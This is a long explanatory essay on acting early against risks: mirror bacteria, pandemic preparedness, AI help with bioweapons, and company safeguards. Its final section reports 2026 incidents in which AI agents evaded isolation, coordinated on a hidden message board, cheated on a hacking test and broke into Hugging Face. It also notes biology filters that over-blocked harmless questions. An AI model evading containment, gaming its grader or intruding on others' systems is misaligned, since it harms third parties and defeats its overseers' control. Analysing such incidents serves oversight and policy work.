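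In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and would often fail to recognize mirror molecules. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly slip through tiny breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep multiplying until they killed their host, which could be a person, another animal or a plant.

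Mirror bacteria might be hard to remove from the environment. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. *E. coli* can grow on such nutrients alone, so its mirror version should be able to.

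Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species, and they asked for evidence that would prove them wrong. Most of the 38 authors had been skeptical at first, and some had a good deal to lose. Two of them, Adamala and Glass, describe in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* how they had started work on a mirror cell in about 2018. The National Science Foundation funded such a project in 2019 with a grant of $3 million or $4 million, depending on the account.

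### Objections to the warning

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks limits on basic research would be premature. Zhu (2025) points out that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long, the longest anyone had reported. A bacterium contains hundreds to thousands of different components, and scientists could not yet assemble even an ordinary cell from its parts. He compares a ban to outlawing alternating current long before cities had electricity.

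Zhu also doubts that the immune system would be so helpless. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins, so immune cells might recognize some of the mirror versions. A commenter on the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* sees less than a 1 percent chance that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous to people than the original. The commenter argues that the body can make antibodies against many kinds of unnatural substances, including some plastics.

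These are serious objections, and scientists can test them without making a mirror bacterium, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls this the next big thing to check. But even if the body can make some antibodies, it may not make them quickly enough, and plants do not make antibodies at all.

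David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, argues that mirror bacteria would be less of a threat than drug-resistant bacteria or new viruses from animals. He thinks their toxins would probably not work on us and that chemists could make mirror versions of our antibiotics. *The Dangers of Mirror Life*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, replies that even without working toxins, bacteria growing without limit could be dangerous, as a tumor is. Mirror antibiotics might save hospital patients, but nobody could give them to every forest and wild animal.

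The two sides disagree less about timing than they appear to, since Adamala and colleagues also thought that mirror life was at least a decade away. Zhu suggests waiting to write binding rules until scientists have assembled the first ordinary self-copying cell from biological parts. His proposal resembles the "if-then" commitments that Karnofsky recommends for AI, but it depends on everyone agreeing when that point has been reached.

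Decisions about mirror life may be needed soon. In July 2026 scientists announced SpudCell, an artificial cell that can feed, grow and copy itself, although *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (Internazionale, 2026) describes it as a step towards a true synthetic cell. George Church, an author of the 2024 warning about mirror life, considers it a significant advance. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still put mirror life 10 to 30 years away.

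### What funders and governments had done by late 2026

Almost nobody defends making a mirror bacterium. Its main use would be to make mirror molecules for medicine, which last longer in the body because our enzymes cannot break them down. But the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without bacteria. The benefit is so small that even the commenter's 1 percent risk would be too large.

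The harder question is whether to restrict the steps that lead to a mirror bacterium, especially making a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 because it could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. Some scientists think nobody should make one. Fady would also prefer that, but could accept a mirror ribosome if nobody ever put it into a cell.

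Most of the action so far concerns the bacterium itself. In February 2025, at a meeting marking 50 years since Asilomar, nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work, and a UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The US National Academies held a workshop but issued no recommendation. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international safeguards well before anyone can make such an organism.

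The most concrete measure is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes organisms more dangerous, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to this category. A scientist who fails to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Like the NIH rules of 1976, the American policy does not bind institutions without federal funding. It only encourages them to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping everyone in the country would take a new law. It also does not restrict most purely computational design. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy.

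These measures have probably had few drawbacks so far, because few people wanted to make mirror life. According to Think Global Health, all research aimed at making it appears to have stopped. The warning was probably part of the reason, since several of the scientists who stopped had helped write it. But in an extreme form of the preparedness paradox, if nobody ever makes a mirror bacterium, we may never find out how dangerous it would have been.

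### Whether the same conditions hold elsewhere

Several conditions made it easier to act early in these cases, though not every case had all of them.

| | Few people to persuade | Substitutes available | Warning came from insiders | Measures taken in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in spray cans, 1978 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but the next stage took nine years |
| All CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Only for some uses | No | Yes |
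| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Often, by using weakened bacteria | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes | Only the first stage so far |

About 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could monitor them. But having few companies to persuade does not guarantee action. A single company sold the lead additive for gasoline in the United States in 1925, and it kept its market for another half century. The number of groups to persuade can also grow, as more laboratories will be able to attempt a mirror cell when tools for synthetic biology become cheaper. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore advises the United States to work openly with China, since an agreement among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

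Substitutes probably mattered most for CFCs. Governments banned CFCs in spray cans, where butane worked just as well, nine years before limiting them in refrigerators. By 1987 many uses still had no good replacement, but the treaty guaranteed a market for anyone who invented one. A government can therefore act before a substitute exists if it has good reason to expect one soon. Governments had much less reason to expect substitutes for coal and oil in the 1990s, which is partly why climate treaties have achieved less.

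Insiders understand the technology well enough to propose exactly which experiments to stop, but Asilomar showed that they may leave out questions they would rather not discuss. Correct warnings can also come from outsiders such as Molina and Rowland, who had no connection with the CFC industry.

Staged measures work best when someone reviews them regularly. The Montreal Protocol requires regular scientific reviews, which governments used to tighten it, while the NIH used new evidence to loosen its rules. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott suggest in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* that any law on a new technology should include an expiry date or a compulsory independent review. An expiry date suits a danger that may turn out to be imaginary, but it would be risky for mirror life, because a one-year lapse in the law might give someone enough time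 to make the organism.

AI meets some of these conditions. A small number of companies build the most capable systems, and some of the strongest warnings have come from their own employees. Governments could also introduce limits in stages. But those companies expect enormous profits from AI, and no safer product can do the same job, whereas butane could replace CFCs. Mirror life is easier to give up because hardly anyone would profit from it.

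These three cases cannot show how often early action succeeds. They are well known partly because many people consider them successes, and only the ozone case has a measurable outcome. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is another famous success, but the swine flu program of 1976 also involved few decision-makers and went badly. People easily forget mistaken calls for early action that nobody followed. In 2006 dozens of people in Germany complained of injuries after breathing in a new bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and several went to the hospital. Activists demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology.

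## Preparing for biological dangers

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but ordinary germs cause a frightening new outbreak every few years. Governments usually spend heavily on preparedness afterwards, then cut back as the fear fades. Public health officials call this the cycle of panic and neglect.

### Panic and neglect

| Event | American response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters (2001) and SARS (2003) | Biodefense spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to nearly $8 billion in 2005 | Yearly federal grants for state and local preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020 |
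| Ebola in West Africa (2014) | Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money | By early 2018, as the money ran out, the CDC planned to scale back epidemic prevention in 39 of 49 countries |
| Covid-19 (2020) | Congress spent trillions of dollars, and in 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan | Congress never funded most of the plan, and in 2023 it took back about $27 billion in unspent Covid money |

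The WHO went through a similar cycle. It cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, just before Ebola killed more than 11,000 people.

Some decline is reasonable, because building a laboratory or a stockpile costs more than maintaining it. The state grants also stayed well above their pre-2001 level. But after inflation, they had lost about half their value by the time Covid-19 arrived.

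The money also tends to go towards preventing a repeat of the last disaster. For most of the 2010s, anthrax vaccine took up nearly half the yearly budget of the national medical stockpile, which then ran short of masks in 2020. Researchers in Houston had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but couldn't find anyone to pay for them. The virus that causes SARS is closely related to the one that causes Covid-19.

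In 2025 the Trump administration cut the staff of the federal health department by nearly a quarter, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The department also canceled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed fastest against Covid-19. For 2026 the White House proposed halving the CDC's budget and cutting the agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs by about a third. Congress rejected nearly all of the proposed cuts.

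The United States left the WHO in January 2026. The WHO had already reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Its members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, but countries could not sign it until they agreed on how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them. Those talks continued into 2026.

### January 2020

Early 2020 is a good case for studying how people treat early warnings, because we know roughly what evidence they had on each date. In the last days of 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. Police reprimanded him for making false comments. He caught the disease and died in February 2020.

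By the end of January, Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome and officials had confirmed that it spread from person to person. Of the first 41 hospital patients described in a medical journal, six had died. Researchers at Imperial College London had estimated that about 1,700 people in Wuhan were ill by January 12, when China had confirmed only 41 cases. China had locked down Wuhan, and the WHO had declared an international emergency.

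Nobody yet knew how many mild cases had gone uncounted, so the death rate was very uncertain. It was also unclear how often people without symptoms passed on the virus. A skeptic could point out that SARS had died out after killing 774 people, and that the 2009 flu pandemic had been milder than many people had feared.

The Washington Post ran a headline at the time that flu was a much bigger threat "for now". That was true, since flu was killing thousands of Americans and doctors did not yet know of any killed by the new virus. But flu was following its usual seasonal pattern, while the new virus was spreading among people with no immunity.

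In late January 2020, Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, emailed Scotland's chief medical officer to warn that the WHO's own figures implied that at least half the population would catch the virus within about a year and that hospitals would be overwhelmed. He stressed that this was a central estimate, not the worst case. He had been following reports from Wuhan since early that month, as he describes in *Sounding the Alarm* (2023), a memoir chapter among the exhibits of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. He later discussed the emails in evidence to the Inquiry (2023).

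In the United States, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told reporters on February 25 that disruption to everyday life might be severe. Share prices fell, President Trump was furious, and she soon stopped appearing at the public briefings. Schools across the country closed within a month.

Deaths from Covid-19 lagged behind infections, as AIDS cases had lagged behind HIV infections, but Covid-19 spread much faster. If 1 percent of infected people die about three weeks after infection, and infections double every four days, about 3,800 people will have been infected by the day of the first death.

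### The lost month

The retired judge Heather Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*, her November 2025 statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second set of findings. British ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus, and that the country could not test and trace contacts on the scale a pandemic would need. Yet Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's emergency committee until March 2, and neither the committee nor the Cabinet met during the school holiday in mid-February.

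The Inquiry's executive summary, available in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), gives several reasons for the delay. Johnson was optimistic that the virus would amount to nothing, partly because earlier outbreaks had done little harm in Britain. Officials had also misleadingly assured him that the country was well prepared. The cry-wolf effect therefore probably played some part, although Johnson had other priorities.

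The summary overstates the number of cases outside China by the end of January. It puts them in the thousands, but the WHO had counted only 106, and the thousands were inside China. The danger was still serious, since the virus had reached about 20 countries, but it was less obvious to British ministers than the summary suggests.

Scientific caution added to the delay. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College published an estimate of the death rate on February 11. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson said the government's modeling committee did not report its own estimate until after March 1 because it wanted comparable results from several independent groups. The committee could have released the first estimate with a warning about its uncertainty. Checking results against each other is usually good practice, but if infections double every four days, they grow more than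 twentyfold in 18 days.

In early March the government planned to slow the virus rather than stop it. Its advisers wanted to save the strictest measures until nearer the peak, partly because they feared people would tire of them. The Inquiry found that "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioral science. By March 13 the advisers had realized there were several times as many cases as they had thought. The government asked people to avoid social contact on March 16 and ordered a lockdown on March 23.

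### How many deaths were avoidable

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. Its summary said modeling had "established" that this would have prevented 48 percent of deaths in England's first wave, or about 23,000.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticized this sentence in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It said that a model can't establish such a figure because its results depend on assumptions. It also said that the 23,000 was not the effect of moving the lockdown alone, since Ferguson had confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive but said that the finding was based on all the evidence and still stood.

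It is hard to dispute that acting a week earlier would have prevented many deaths in the first wave. Ferguson puts the doubling time in mid-March at about four days, and at that speed infections more than triple in a week. It is much less clear how many of those deaths could have been prevented only by a lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood has argued that infections were already falling before March 23, in which case the voluntary measures caused much of the decline. The Inquiry itself thought that if those measures had come sooner, a lockdown might not have been necessary.

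Other critics object to the cost. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that, by any reasonable estimate, the restrictions cost well over £30,000 for each year of life they saved, the limit Britain's health service usually applies to new medicines. Woolhouse called lockdown "disproportionate" and a failure of public health policy, according to The Spectator's *The Covid inquiry asked the wrong questions of Neil Ferguson* (2023).

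Woolhouse, who was among the first to give the warning, was also among the strongest critics of lockdowns. His position is consistent, because the high cost of lockdowns is a good argument for having acted in February. That month the government could have expanded testing, bought masks and planned how to protect care homes, for far less than it cost to close the economy.

### Whether SARS and MERS made a difference

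SARS killed people mainly in East Asia and Canada in 2003. MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. If earlier deaths make governments act faster, these places should have done better against COVID-19 in 2020.

| Place | Earlier deaths from SARS or MERS | Reported Covid-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 37 | 0.3 |
| Singapore | 33 | 5 |
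| South Korea | 38 | 18 |
| Hong Kong | 299 | 20 |
| Canada | 44 | 410 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 5 |
| Australia | 0 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 1,100 |

The Asian governments did act quickly, partly because of the earlier outbreaks. Taiwan had set up a national command center after SARS, and its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on December 31, 2019. After MERS, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency. Officials met test makers in late January 2020 and approved the first kit on February 4.

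But New Zealand and Australia, which had no deaths from SARS or MERS, did about as well. Both are surrounded by sea and closed their borders early, when they had few infections. Taiwan and Singapore are islands too, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Many people in East Asia were also already used to wearing masks. With so few places to compare, nobody can separate these causes cleanly.

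The deaths from SARS were not enough to keep Canada prepared for another outbreak. After SARS, the province of Ontario stockpiled about 55 million high-grade masks, but by 2017 most of its emergency supplies had expired. In 2006, a public inquiry into SARS recommended that hospitals protect their staff without waiting for scientific certainty, but in 2020 Canadian health authorities again argued over whether there was enough evidence to give nurses better masks.

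A government can also learn from another country's outbreak. MERS deaths in South Korea led to a new law there. British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, but the rehearsal changed very little, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that Britain had gone on planning mainly for influenza.

### AI and biological weapons

Some people now fear that someone will deliberately start an outbreak with help from AI. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. They reason that few people who want to kill on a large scale have the skills to make a biological weapon, and that AI could supply those skills. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people."

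There is some evidence that AI has relevant knowledge. In a 2025 test on solving laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the virologists who took it. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Skeptics point out that the deadliest biological attack in the United States in modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The FBI concluded that an army biodefense scientist had sent the letters. Skeptics also cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money, its own laboratories and trained scientists, but failed in its attempts at biological weapons and killed people with a chemical weapon instead.

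Abi Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and unattractive, because an attacker can't aim a virus or decide when it will spread. AI makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too, so it may not make biological weapons more appealing by comparison. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the blogger almauroni asks why an angry loner would struggle with a germ when he could buy a rifle.

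The blogger jefftk, who works on detecting new pathogens, replies to the argument from history in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023). Terrorists usually have political aims, which a pandemic would not serve. But a few people think the world would be better without humans. They have no reason to attempt a small attack, so past attacks are little guide to what they would do if a large one became possible.

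How much reassurance we can take from decades without a major biological attack depends largely on how many people have the skills to carry one out. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans have the resources to misuse a virus's genome. One said tens of thousands and the other said fewer than 100. If one capable person in a million tried each year, 20,000 capable people would make an average of one attempt every 50 years, and 70 would make one every 14,000 years. Decades without a major attack fit either estimate. If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 100, the larger estimate would imply two attempts a year and the smaller would imply one about every 140 years, though many attempts would fail.

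Olvera adds that advocacy groups have an incentive to focus on the worst case, while many of the people who know most work in government or laboratories and do not write about the subject publicly. This is a good reason to ask practitioners, as she did, but they could still be wrong about future AI, which few of them have studied.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gives beginners practical skill. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters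 turned off.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This result supports the skeptics' view that information from a computer does not easily become laboratory skill. It also contradicted the predictions of specialists and skilled forecasters, who had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to finish. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, but here they overestimated how much it would help people.

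So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out an effect from AI. If AI had roughly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

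The trial also provides little evidence about people with training, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask better questions. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about trained people than about novices. On the other hand, the participants had some things easier than an attacker would, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide.

The most obvious limitation is that the models date from the middle of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial's results to estimate the worst case for newer models. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026, and with some trained biologists among the participants, would be far more useful than arguing further about the first trial.

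### Safeguards without proof

AI companies did not wait for such a trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards. They included filters that block help with biological and other weapons capable of causing mass casualties, and more than 100 measures to prevent theft of the model.

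Anthropic's policy at the time required such safeguards if a model reached a certain level of danger, or if the company could not yet show that the model was well below that level, so the burden of proof was on those who thought the model was safe. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the system as if it could.

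Precautions like these produce many false alarms. Suppose that ten in every million questions about biology come from someone planning harm, and that a filter stops nine of those ten but also blocks 1 percent of harmless questions. For every nine dangerous questions it stops, it will block about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if each false alarm does little harm, as with a smoke detector, but false alarms do more harm if they hold up medical research.

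An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and poor execution. The biologist objected that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic accepted part of this complaint. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August but still barred riskier subjects such as virology.

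The blocks have also become less disruptive. When the latest version, Fable 5.2, refuses a biology request, a less capable model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Approved research organizations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Precautions that prove too burdensome should be adjusted in this way. The changes took months, whereas biologists waited years for looser rules on recombinant DNA. Anthropic says the newer filters protect just as well, but outsiders have little way to check.

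### Judging the next threshold

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches the lower one if it could help significantly with existing weapons, and the higher one if it could help significantly with new ones. In September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

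These judgments are becoming harder to make. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it also placed that model below the higher threshold, but its *Claude Fable 5* report called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but doubted that the company's tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

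The wording of the higher threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now describes one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, and the company made the change as its models were approaching the threshold.

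An "if-then" commitment works only if the condition that triggers it stays fixed or someone independent approves any change. Anthropic sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and loses sales if a model fails them. Its decision in 2025 to add safeguards it might not need is good evidence of caution, but a government can't rely on every company to be equally cautious.

### Defenses against any outbreak

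A government can prepare for a pandemic without first settling the argument about AI, because many defenses work whether a germ comes from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker. Suppose a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has a 2 percent chance of arising naturally each year and would cost $10 trillion. A program that reduced the damage by a tenth would save $20 billion a year on average. At a cost of $10 billion a year, it would be worthwhile even if AI added nothing to the danger. Someone who thought AI added another percentage point to the yearly risk would value the program at $30 billion a year.

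| Defense | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Finds an outbreak while it is small | Useless if nobody acts on it |
| Protective equipment | Works on the first day, even against an unknown germ that spreads through the air | Expires, and people have to wear it |
| Vaccine capacity | Can protect most of the population for months or years | Takes months, and may fail for some germs |

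Surveillance can allow action before anyone is hurt. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to almost a million children. No child in the city is known to have been paralyzed. As with other successful precautions, nobody can say how many would have been without it. But Britain also had a warning about Covid-19 in February 2020, and surveillance would have helped little without a plan to act.

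Vaccines probably did more than anything else to end the emergency phase of Covid-19. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genome, but needed another 11 months for trials and approval. Estimates of how many deaths Covid vaccines prevented vary widely. Researchers at Imperial College calculated 14.4 million in the vaccines' first year, while a 2025 study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford put the total at about 2.5 million through 2024. Even the lower figure would justify paying to keep vaccine factories ready. But scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for 40 years without success, so a country can't count on having a vaccine for every germ.

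Protective equipment can shield people from infection until a vaccine arrives. A reusable respirator costs perhaps $30 and lasts for years, so a country could equip 50 million essential workers for about $1.5 billion. That would let hospitals, power stations and food suppliers keep running even if nobody yet understood the disease.

General defenses do not replace measures aimed at attackers. In an article that almauroni quotes, Junaid Nabi of RAND argues that spending on natural pandemics crowds out work such as monitoring suspicious purchases and tracing an attack to its source. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what a customer wants and why. Many already do, but Transformer reported in February 2026 that no American law required it. Two senators had just introduced a bill that would. Screening costs little compared with a pandemic, so the case for it does not depend on AI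 making an attack likely.

All of these defenses need steady funding in years when nothing happens. In 2006, when people feared bird flu, California bought three mobile hospitals and 50 million high-grade masks. It stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save up to $5.8 million a year. In April 2020 the state agreed to pay nearly $1 billion for masks.

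## AI incidents as warning shots

A proposal prepared before a disaster helps only if something persuades legislators to adopt it. Some people who fear AI expect legislators to be persuaded by a warning shot, a limited incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

An incident works as a warning shot if it meets four conditions: someone notices it, investigators trace it to the danger in question, it leads to a remedy that works, and it comes early enough for the remedy to matter. The leap-year fault that shut down an aluminum plant in 1996 met all four, since it led staff at the sister plant to switch to manual control in time. The 1991 fire at Knowsley Heights did not meet them all, because Britain still had no effective remedy when Grenfell Tower burned 26 years later.

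### The incidents of 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training a research model that it did not intend to release. It ran many copies of the model as separate agents and meant to keep most of them apart from one another and off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions by leaving notes for each other in a system that supplied software to all of them and reaching the internet through it.

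In July OpenAI ran the model on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents that were stuck pooled their discoveries and began searching other companies' systems for help. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, ran their own programs on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents coordinated, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

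The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answers by cheating. But their written reasoning shows that they wrongly expected OpenAI's automatic grader to check how they had found the answers, so they kept looking for ways to satisfy it.

Other companies soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. Meta confirmed one, and Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* explains that the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and a second OpenAI incident, happened because an Israeli testing firm called Irregular had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

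### Loss of control or careless testing

People disagreed about what these incidents revealed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". In a post quoted by Common Dreams, she argued that the OpenAI agents were doing an assigned task with access they had been given, and that the fault lay in how the company rewarded them. The companies had deliberately turned off some of the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares such tests to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe.

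Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute drew the opposite lesson from the same facts. He pointed out that "the AI itself was the attacker" and that nobody had used the model to hurt Hugging Face.

It helps to separate the incidents by how the models reached the internet.

| Incident | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | They exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems |
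| Anthropic's four, Meta's, and OpenAI's second | Irregular left a connection open by mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5, tested by Britain's AI Security Institute | The testers gave it access on purpose |

Irregular told reporters that its incidents "did not involve a sandbox escape", according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. A sandbox is a sealed environment for testing models, and Irregular was right that this environment was not sealed. The open connection explains how a model could reach another company, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked one.

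OpenAI's second incident has a fairly innocent explanation. Irregular had given the model a fictional target, and the model hacked a real website with the same name. Anthropic was more critical of its own models. It had told them they were in a simulation, but judged that they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. A leak can't be blamed for the model's behavior in the British test, where it took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

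The case against the Hugging Face agents is the strongest. One agent's reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of its task, but the attack went ahead. Hanania's comparison to a car crash test is also weakest here, because these agents left the test environment and damaged somebody else's property. Since OpenAI had built the model for internal use, the safeguards on its public products would not have protected anyone.

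Both readings are partly right, because the tests were badly isolated and the models also did things nobody had asked for. The agents were trying to pass a test, so none of this shows that AI wants to hurt people. But the people who warn about loss of control have mostly feared a system that does damage in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

### Noticing and tracing

The first message between OpenAI's agents dates from May 12. A team at the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security problem did not know about it. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the software system and it failed. OpenAI's repair happened to erase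 the message board, and the company restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by July 8.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems, and the next day the company's investigators connected it to the attack, more than two months after the agents' first message. OpenAI's staff had treated each earlier sign as a routine problem, much as NASA had treated foam strikes on the shuttle. Outsiders also discovered some of the other intrusions. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public software repository. The company later confirmed the activity but called it benign.

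Reporting laws would not reliably reveal such events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable models. Both mostly require a company to report an incident only after it has done harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a dangerous model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report a single case of smallpox at once, whether or not anyone else has caught it.

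SB 53 has one trigger that does not require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and it might have covered the Hugging Face agents. But good rules for near misses are hard to write. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on ten cases. Five qualified for the highest level of response and two for a lower one, but three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

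On July 23, two representatives, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill requires reports only of events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when they happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack happened during a structured test. The draft was dated July 13, before the attack was publicly known, and the sponsors did not revise it to cover the incident.

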